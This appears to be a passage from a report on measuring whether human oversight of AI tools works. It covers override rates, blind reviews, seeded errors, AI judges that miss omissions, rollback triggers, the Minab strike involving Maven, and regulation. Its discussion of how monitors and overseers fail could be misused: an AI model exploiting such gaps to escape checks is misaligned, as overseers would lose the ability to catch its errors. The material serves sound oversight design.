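|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Count the summaries whose verdict analysts reverse | A fall: better summaries, or less checking |
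| Time to act | Log the minutes from alert to escalation decision | A fall: faster work, or skipped steps |
| Disagreement | Have an analyst judge a sample of alerts before seeing the summary | A rise: a worse tool, unfamiliar alerts, or less skilled analysts |
| Unaided checks | Withhold the summary from one alert in 20, at random | A fall in accuracy: lost skill, or harder alerts |
| Near misses | Record errors that somebody caught before they did harm | A rise: more errors, or more willingness to report them |

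Analysts override a summary only when they notice a disagreement and act on it, so there can be fewer overrides than disagreements. If analysts disagree with 15% of summaries when they judge the alerts first, but override only 5% in ordinary work, they are probably accepting some verdicts they would not have reached themselves.

Every signal has at least two explanations, so evaluators should plot the signals together, along with the dates of updates, the number of alerts and the staff on each shift. To assess time to act, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests comparing the time available for a review with the time a competent reviewer needs. If a proper check of a summary takes three minutes and the median analyst spends 40 seconds, most summaries are not getting a proper check.

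### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Suppose analysts override 10% of summaries in the first month and 5% in the sixth. Let *e* be the share of summaries that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong summaries that analysts override, and *f* the share of correct summaries that they override. The override rate is then

O = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The tool's log gives only O, and very different situations can produce the same value. Here are some invented numbers for 1,000 summaries:

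| | Wrong summaries | Wrong ones overridden | Correct ones overridden | Override rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 125 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 45 |
| Sixth month, better tool | 60 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 20 |
| Sixth month, less checking | 125 | 40 | 10 | 5% | 85 |

The same fall in overrides could mean that errors have more than halved or almost doubled.

A rate of zero is easier to interpret. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its output. But *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and recommends also reviewing individual cases. Operators can be wrong to reject an output. In MedLog's records from a Vietnamese hospital, clinicians dismissed or doubted five alerts in the six hours before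 one tetanus patient's condition became severe. The patient's records also contained 20 false alarms, which may explain the doubt.

Asking operators how carefully they check won't establish whether their checks catch errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects because their generic checks could not reveal them.

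### Blind second reviews

In a blind second review, another analyst works through the original alert without seeing the summary or the first analyst's decision. In the example, analysts accepted 950 summaries in the sixth month. A review of 200 of these would find about 4 errors if the tool had improved, and about 18 if analysts were checking less.

The blinding matters because a wrong suggestion can mislead the reviewer too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms. The paper also recommends reviewing random samples of cases where both sides agreed and of cases that nobody flagged.

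At 64 alerts a night, the desk handles 448 a week. Reviewing a random sample of 40 takes eight hours at 12 minutes each. But if one alert in fifty is a real attack, the sample will usually contain at most one. The centre should also review every confirmed attack, some alerts from busy shifts, and some from the first days after an update. It has to report these targeted cases separately, because pooling them with the random ones would probably overstate the usual error rate.

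Using a second AI model as the reviewer would be much cheaper. Abou Mrad and colleagues call such a model an AI judge and report that it can miss omissions. In one study, AI judges were little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed. Their performance partly recovered when they checked each fact in the source against the note. Results can also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Since omissions are the summarising tool's main fault, the centre still needs people to review some cases.

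### Seeded test cases

A seeded test case is one with a known answer that evaluators slip into the normal queue. If the centre seeds 50 alerts with wrong summaries, analysts should catch about 33 if only the tool has changed, and about 16 if they are checking less. The alerts themselves must be invented, because a wrong summary of a real alert could hide an attack. The software should block any action on them and reveal the test as soon as the analyst decides. Seeding is harder on wards because a nurse cannot visit an invented patient, so wards may have to rely on blind reviews and simulations.

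Airports already use this method. Their X-ray machines project images of weapons and bombs onto pictures of passengers' bags, and in many places screeners who miss too many have to retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport caught 88% of these images. But when 51 screeners rated a sample of 600, they judged about a third to contain visible flaws or unrealistic scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners can recognise test images, the 88% partly measures how well they recognise them. Invented alerts therefore need believable machine names, times and log entries.

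Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters on a screen. They found more of the real targets when the researchers scattered test trials among the rest, probably because targets then seemed more common. The benefit depended on how often the test trials contained the same letter as the real ones. Seeded alerts might similarly keep analysts attentive, but mainly to the kinds of error that are seeded. If every seeded summary includes an invented web address, analysts may get good at checking addresses and still miss an omitted fact. The catch rate would then overstate how well they check, so the seeded errors should vary.

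Seeding errors can also show why people miss them, if the software logs which evidence they opened. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts that each contained at most one planted wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the source, and all of them when it could look up nine. It corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it. People may behave differently, but the same analysis would show whether analysts fail to open the evidence, which calls for more time or a better display, or open it and fail to recognise the problem, which calls for training.

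### When to retest and when to roll back

Weekly error counts vary by chance, so a slow decline is easy to miss. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small excesses over time. In the first month, 45 of the 900 accepted summaries were wrong, or 5%, so 40 random reviews of accepted summaries would find 2 errors a week on average. The centre might allow 3 and calculate

new total = previous total + errors found − 3, or zero if this is negative

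It would investigate when the total reaches 6:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose such charts for tracking how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. In the Swiss deployment, Noori and colleagues used one to track the difference in the model's accuracy between men and women. The difference briefly crossed the warning line and then fell back, probably because some periods included few patients. A crossing should therefore lead to an investigation, not an automatic shutdown of the tool.

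As in the pilot, the centre should set its other triggers in advance:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model, or someone changes its instructions | Run it on a fixed set of old alerts, then review new ones |
| Analysts catch fewer than half of the seeded errors | Find out why, and repeat the staged cases |
| A new source of alerts arrives, or a third of the analysts are new | Repeat the baseline measurements and the staged cases |
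| An analyst closes a real attack as harmless after a faulty summary | Withdraw summaries for that type of alert and review the incident |
| More errors get through than before the tool arrived | Return to the previous version, or to work without summaries |

The fixed set of old alerts shows whether the tool's behaviour has changed, but the centre also needs new cases to test whether the tool copes with current attacks.

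A rollback also needs a workable fallback. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that switching off an AI judge may remove a safeguard, and recommend checking the fallback before release. For example, two analysts can't manage 16 alerts an hour without the summaries, so the centre would have to keep extra staff on call or limit the load for a rollback to be feasible.

### Reviewing an incident without hindsight

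Reviewers who know how an incident ended can easily pick out the clue that mattered. The operator saw that clue among many others that did not. A fair review therefore reconstructs the situation up to the moment of the decision, and leaves the outcome until later. Suppose an analyst closed an alert as harmless at 03:12, and by morning an attacker had encrypted the backups. The review might find the following:

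| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| What did the analyst see? | The summary, but not the full log, which was on a second tab |
| What did the tool show? | "Routine backup traffic", with no mention that the machine shared an administrator account with one that had raised an alert 20 minutes earlier |
| What else demanded attention? | Nine other alerts were waiting, and the senior analyst was on the phone |
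| How did similar cases normally go? | In the past 90 nights, analysts closed 134 alerts with similar summaries without phoning the owner, and 133 were harmless |

The centre should respond differently because of the last row. Telling the analyst to be more careful would achieve little, since the usual practice had worked 133 times. Phoning the owner in all 134 cases would have taken about 11 hours at 5 minutes per call, or between 7 and 8 minutes a night. Stopping such an attack is worth that time, so the centre might well make the call compulsory for this type of alert.

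Evaluators can also test how much hindsight has affected their judgement. They mix the reconstructed case in with ordinary cases and give the set to ten analysts who don't know about the incident and who work under similar time pressure. If eight of them close the alert, the original analyst's decision was normal. It may still have been unsafe, in which case the usual practice has to change.

This kind of review needs records that many organisations don't keep. A MedLog record has nine parts: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, its output, the outcome, and any feedback. It would preserve what the tool showed, but not the length of the queue or the senior analyst's phone call. Reviewers have to get those details from other logs, matched by case and time, and from interviews held within a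 day or so. They should also ask whether the operator could have changed the outcome. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control but weaken it in practice.

### An AI agent that audits written procedures

Once a review finds that practice and procedure differ, somebody has to decide which to change and then change it. *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025) describes an AI agent used to help with this. Eight engineers took turns supporting an online data service, using a runbook, a set of documents on how to diagnose and fix problems. In the first eight weeks, the agent posted a first assessment of each new incident ticket, typically within 36 seconds. In the next nine weeks, it also reviewed each ticket after the engineers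 had resolved it. It compared its first assessment with the actions they had recorded, looked for gaps in the runbook and suggested edits, which an engineer had to approve.

| | First phase | Second phase, with audits |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 77 | 155 |
| Runbook updates | 28 | 21 |
| Updates per ticket | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Average days to resolve an automatic alarm | 4.2 | 4.7 |

(These totals come from adding up the weekly figures. The study's discussion mentions only 28 updates for all 17 weeks.)

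D'Antonio and Xie report that incidents were resolved faster and that the engineers wanted to keep the system. Resolution times fell late in the first phase but rose in the second, and engineers updated the runbook less often after the audits began. This doesn't prove that the audits failed, because engineers had twice as many tickets and less time to write, and a fuller runbook may need fewer additions. The runbook grew by a third over the study, but by a rough measure its wording became slightly less specific. The study had no comparison group, so the audits' contribution is unknown.

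The idea is still promising because it checks the procedure against practice after every incident instead of waiting for a serious one. Human approval was necessary. In one case, the agent recommended checking a log file that did not exist, and an engineer rejected the edit. D'Antonio and Xie also advise against letting the agent read its own earlier feedback, since this can reinforce its mistakes.

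But the agent saw only what engineers wrote in the ticket, which is work-as-disclosed, and a recorded shortcut may be unsafe to copy. Before accepting an edit, the engineer should ask whether the runbook, the practice or neither needs to change. A team could test the audits by running them on a random half of its closed tickets, then counting how many of the resulting edits someone used in a later incident.

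### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two US missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

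According to these officials, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US intelligence still listed it as a military site. By 2017, satellite images showed walls separating the school from the compound. An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The outdated entry went into Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled software for combining intelligence and planning operations. Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work on target lists that had taken hours, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Nobody from the military's civilian-protection teams reviewed the site. Staff cuts had reduced the team at the responsible command from ten people to one.

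Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system itself decided to attack the school. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

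The official findings might resolve some of this, but the Pentagon has repeatedly held them back. In July, CNN reported a delay to the intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said officials wanted to wait until after the elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

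Until then, the public evidence comes mostly from anonymous officials, who may have reasons to blame the software, the data or each other. The explanations also overlap, because an outdated entry does more damage when people have less time to question it. An evaluator would need different records to examine each one:

| Explanation | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Outdated intelligence | Every version of the site's entry, the dates of its images, and a list of who could read the 2019 note |
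| Ignored warnings | When each warning arrived, who received it and what they did |
| Over-reliance on AI | What each reviewer's screen showed, which sources they opened, and how often they rejected other targets |
| A software fault | Maven's version, settings, inputs and outputs, and what contracts and training said it would check |
| Too little time or staff | The number of targets per reviewer, the minutes spent on each, and the same figures from earlier operations |

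The evaluator would also need to know how similar cases went. If reviewers caught 30 other outdated entries that day and missed this one, the checks worked but were not sufficient. If they caught none, there may have been no real check. The evaluator would also need to look at operations before Maven, because staff might have acted on the same wrong entry without it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, he said, a military can't tell whether its tools make things better or worse.

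Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions have already caught some anomalies. They may well help, but they are also a reason to retest people and software together, because staff who already expected Maven to catch outdated information now have more reason to leave that check to the software. An exercise with planted outdated entries, including some that the new functions miss, would show whether staff still check for themselves.

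## Judging whether the evidence supports deployment

Somebody has to accept, limit, redesign or reject the tool, usually before all this evidence exists. That person might be a chief nurse or the head of a security centre, and may not have run any of the tests. Each kind of evidence supports different decisions:

| Evidence | Decisions it can support | What it cannot justify by itself |
|---|---|---|
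| Component test | Reject a weak tool, or choose a version for further tests | Accepting a tool that people will act on |
| Staged test | Redesign the display, exclude cases where people miss the tool's errors, or start a pilot | A claim about the size of the benefit in live work |
| Stress test | Set a maximum workload, minimum staffing and a fallback | A claim that failures will be rare |
| Observed pilot | Fix data links and training, extend the pilot, or stop it | A claim that the tool caused an improvement |
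| Randomised trial | Accept or reject the tested version at similar sites | A claim that rare disasters will not happen |
| Monitoring | Continue, restrict or withdraw the tool | A claim that people do better with the tool than without it |

Rejecting a tool takes less evidence than accepting it. If a component test shows that the summarising tool leaves out important facts in half of all alerts, evaluators can reject it without a trial. A high score on the same test would justify only further testing.

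An approval should name the model version, the users, the types of case and the highest workload that the tests covered. If the staged tests stopped at 12 alerts an hour, the approval should not cover higher rates. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety organisation ECRI, urges buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026).

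### Frequent small gains and rare severe losses

Many tools help a little in most cases and occasionally do serious harm, as predictions did in the nurse experiment. Suppose the summaries save 3 minutes per alert. At 64 alerts a night, that comes to about 1,170 hours a year, worth $70,000 at $60 an hour. The centre also faces about 467 real attacks a year. Later defences stop most of the attacks that analysts miss, but one in ten causes a breach costing $200,000, so a missed attack costs $20,000 on average. Staged cases suggest the following changes:

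| | Real attacks per year | Change in share missed | Change in missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary right | 409 | 2 points lower | 8 fewer |
| Summary wrong | 58 | 30 points higher | 17 more |

With the tool, analysts would miss 9 more attacks a year, at a cost of $180,000, so it does more harm than good even though it helps with seven alerts in eight. These results support a redesign, because if the vendor halved the number of faulty summaries, the tool would prevent as many missed attacks as it caused and the centre would keep the time savings.

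The 30-point estimate is uncertain, though. If it comes from 40 staged cases with a wrong summary and 40 without any summary, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 48 points. At 12 points, analysts would miss about one fewer attack per year than they do now, and at 48 points, about 20 more. More staged cases with wrong summaries are therefore worth running. A live trial would need about 16 years of alerts to detect a rise in missed attacks from 10% to 12%.

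This calculation treats one $200,000 breach as equal to about 3,300 hours of saved work. A large company may accept that, but a small company should not if a single breach could bankrupt it. The trade is even harder to defend when the loss is a patient's life. Evaluators can instead set a limit on severe losses first, and count the gains only if the tool stays within it. The limit has to account for current performance. Analysts without the tool already miss about 47 attacks a year, which lead to roughly 5 breaches, so a limit of one breach a year would rule out a tool that cut the number to three.

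### What a clean record shows

A pilot often ends without any serious failure. The rule of three then gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If *n* independent cases produce no failure, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. This is because a tool with failure rate *p* has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of completing *n* cases without a failure. For a rate of 1% and 300 cases, that probability is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

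If a tool has no serious failures in 300 cases, its true rate of serious failure could still be as high as about 1%, which would mean 234 failures a year at the triage desk. Lowering this upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 cases without a serious failure. A single serious failure among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

Only cases where the failure could have occurred count towards *n*. If the failure is a missed attack, 300 alerts include only about 6 attacks that the tool could miss. A tool that catches all 6 could still have a miss rate of up to 39%. This figure comes from the full formula because the shortcut is too rough for so few cases. The cases also need to resemble future ones, including those on busy nights.

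The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only half of them, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2% after 300 cases with no reported failures. ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, about the past year. Of these, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. An organisation whose staff can't tell whether they have seen an error shouldn't treat a lack of reports as evidence that there were no errors.

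### A search tool for health records

In January 2024, a 40-bed hospital in Wisconsin gave 176 staff access to an AI tool that searches and summarises patients' records, including PDFs and faxes. *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings* (Vardoulakis, 2025) reports 93% adoption after three months and large gains in satisfaction and perceived speed. Google funded the study and developed the tool with MEDITECH, which sells the record system. Four authors worked for Google and one for MEDITECH.

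The researchers observed 21 staff before the launch, watched three people attempt 12 set tasks, surveyed staff before and after the launch, and interviewed four users. Evaluators often skip these steps. The early tests showed that staff needed an introduction to how the tool organises information.

The headline figures are weaker evidence of regular use than they seem. The "adoption" figure counts the 163 people who had opened the tool at least once. Staff made more than 4,000 searches in three months, an average of roughly 25 per user, or two a week. That could reflect steady occasional use, or frequent use by a few people and a single try by many others.

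Of the 69 people who answered the question about speed after the launch, 63 (91%) felt the tool was faster than the old search, but nobody timed them. Only 18 people answered this question in both surveys. Of these, 17 rated the new tool as faster than the previous system, but 9 had already said the same about the old one.

The rise in satisfaction is harder to dismiss, from 2 to 15 of the 19 people who answered both times. But only 73 people, or 41% of those with access, completed the second survey, and those who disliked the tool may have been less likely to respond. (The printed response rate of 57% fits the 128 people who had joined the research programme, not all 176.)

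| Question | What the study offers | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do staff want to use the tool? | Most who responded liked it | Searches per person over a longer period |
| Does it save time? | Most who responded felt that it did | The same tasks, timed with the old and new search |
| Does it miss or invent facts? | No evidence | Searches of records with known contents |
| Do staff notice when it does? | No evidence | A staged record whose only mention of an allergy is in a fax that the tool misses |
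| Do patients benefit? | No evidence | A randomised comparison of outcomes |

The study supports continuing the pilot at this hospital, improving the training and trying the tool at a second hospital. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one site and that the effect on clinical measures needs more research. Yet they conclude that user-centred research during deployment ensures that tools are "safe for use in any setting". The study did not measure errors, so it cannot support that conclusion.

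### What guidance and law ask for

Rules rarely specify how much evidence is enough. Most require that people be able to oversee the tool, but don't require proof that people and the tool perform well together.

| Source | Status | Does it require evidence of joint performance? |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI, for early clinical use | Voluntary reporting guideline from 2022 | No, but it asks researchers to report parts of it |
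| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No, only that people can oversee the tool and that someone competent does |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on real-world performance | Draft guidance, a request for comments and a discussion paper | No general requirement |
| European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), on human-AI teaming | Guidance from 2024, with specifications proposed in November 2025 | Partly, through older rules for flight decks |
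| US defence law on operational testing | Definition set by statute | Largely, because typical users take part in the test |

DECIDE-AI, by Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, is a reporting guideline for studies of AI decision support in early live use. Researchers following it should report how far users agreed with the tool, why they departed from its advice, what errors occurred, and how quickly users learned. The guideline doesn't require a comparison with people working alone or set a standard that a tool must meet. The search-tool study reports on training and ease of use but gives no results on errors.

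The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Overseers who can do all this may still not do it when it matters. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved the dangerous command even though they were free to reject it.

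A regulator could perhaps read more into the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but the article contains no test or threshold. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier describe how hard it is to legally enforce a duty about awareness. They also argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance.

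The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires organisations that use the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk, and report serious incidents. The logs could help an evaluator measure joint performance, but the article doesn't require anyone to measure it.

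The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the start dates in July 2026. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, emergency dispatch and the triage of emergency patients. For medical devices and other regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November, confirms these dates and notes that they no longer depend on when technical standards are ready.

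A hospital that installs a tool before the relevant date may be exempt from these duties unless the tool's design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also exclude tools used solely for convenience or efficiency from the definition of "safety component", unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor might use this exclusion to argue that a summarising tool in a power company's control room is not high-risk.

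In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the US FDA acknowledges that tests on stored data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing real-world conditions. It also asks how people's use of a device affects performance over time, but proposes no requirements. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime was still not final in October 2026. An older, more demanding FDA guideline covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. It recommends comparing how well clinicians read the images with and without the software.

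The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices proposes benchmark tests followed by "clinical confirmation". According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this confirmation could range from a test on stored patient data, through running the device without showing clinicians its output, to a prospective study. The first two would not test how well clinicians and the device perform together.

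The FDA is also paying for better monitoring. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced a contract to track how AI devices perform in US hospitals, using 12 months of data. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so buyers must wait for the results.

EASA's guidance distinguishes two kinds of human-AI teaming. In cooperation, the AI helps a person reach that person's goal under a fixed division of tasks, while in collaboration the two work together towards a shared goal. The guidance sets design objectives, such as a shared understanding of the situation, but does not bind manufacturers. EASA's older specifications for large aeroplanes require manufacturers to show that trained crews can do their tasks safely with the installed equipment. This requirement comes close to asking for evidence of how well crews and equipment perform together, but manufacturers don't have to compare the results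 with those of crews working without the equipment.

US defence law goes furthest, defining operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland research centre, quotes this definition. The workshop recommended evaluating people and machine as one system, but its recommendations are not official policy.

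Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield and varied who classified the roads, who chose the route and who could overrule whom. These changes significantly affected the results even though the technical performance stayed the same, which is a reason to test the whole arrangement of people and tool. The simulated people followed simple rules, so the results can't be used to predict how soldiers would perform. But they suggest that approval for a tool to advise people should not extend to letting it act alone, subject to a human veto.

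### The case against heavy evaluation

A long study may end after the vendor has replaced the tool, as METR's first trial of coding tools shows. Compliance is also expensive, and according to the EU's own regulation, late standards and unprepared national authorities made the burden heavier than expected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to beneficial tools. The Chamber represents device makers, but such delays could harm patients whatever its interests. If the CONCERN trial's estimate is right, the score might have prevented roughly 90 of the 265 deaths in the units without it.

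Hospitals have to weigh the harm from delaying a useful tool against the harm from adopting a bad one. Suppose an alert either prevents two deaths a month across a hospital or causes two, and nobody would notice the harm without a trial. Over five years, immediate rollout prevents 120 deaths or causes 120. If the hospital first runs a six-month trial in half its wards and then keeps the alert only if it helps, it prevents 114 deaths or causes 6. Compared with immediate rollout, the trial leads to 6 more deaths if the alert helps and 114 fewer if it harms, so it is worth running unless the hospital is already more than 95% sure that the alert helps.

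| Time before a new version replaces the alert | How sure the hospital must be to skip the trial |
|---|---|
| 5 years | More than 95% |
| 1 year | More than 75% |
| 6 months | More than 50% |

The objection about outdated tools is therefore serious. The calculation also assumes that the trial's result is correct and provides no information about the next version. A trial is less valuable if it is too small to detect the effect, or if ordinary monitoring would reveal the harm within weeks. But the baseline, the methods for building staged cases and the links between logs and case records can all be reused, which makes the next evaluation cheaper and faster.

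A staged rollout reduces the benefit lost while waiting for evidence. Suppose a hospital has 12 wards and introduces the alert in three of them each month, in random order. Over four months, the wards have the alert for 30 ward-months, compared with 48 under an immediate rollout. In return, the waiting wards provide a comparison for the first three months, and if the first three wards do badly, the other nine never receive the alert. A month of use in three wards can reveal slow responses or frequent false alarms, but probably not a rare fatal error.

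The FDA is considering a similar exchange for medical devices that use generative AI. It may accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that companies in a pilot called TEMPO already collect real-world data while exempt from the usual premarket authorisation. This exchange makes sense only if monitoring can detect harm, but ECRI's Scott Lucas says hospitals lack a consistent way to know whether their AI tools perform as intended. An organisation that wants to test less before rollout should first show that it can catch planted errors and switch the tool off.

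The amount of testing should also depend on how easily people can see and undo a mistake. For a search tool that displays the original document beside each result, a short timed comparison and a monitored pilot may be enough. A tool whose summaries may omit facts needs more testing, because the analyst has no reason to look for what is missing. The triage centre could start by using summaries only for types of alert where a missed attack would do little damage, and use them for other alerts only after the vendor has reduced the omissions and analysts have worked through a new set of staged cases.
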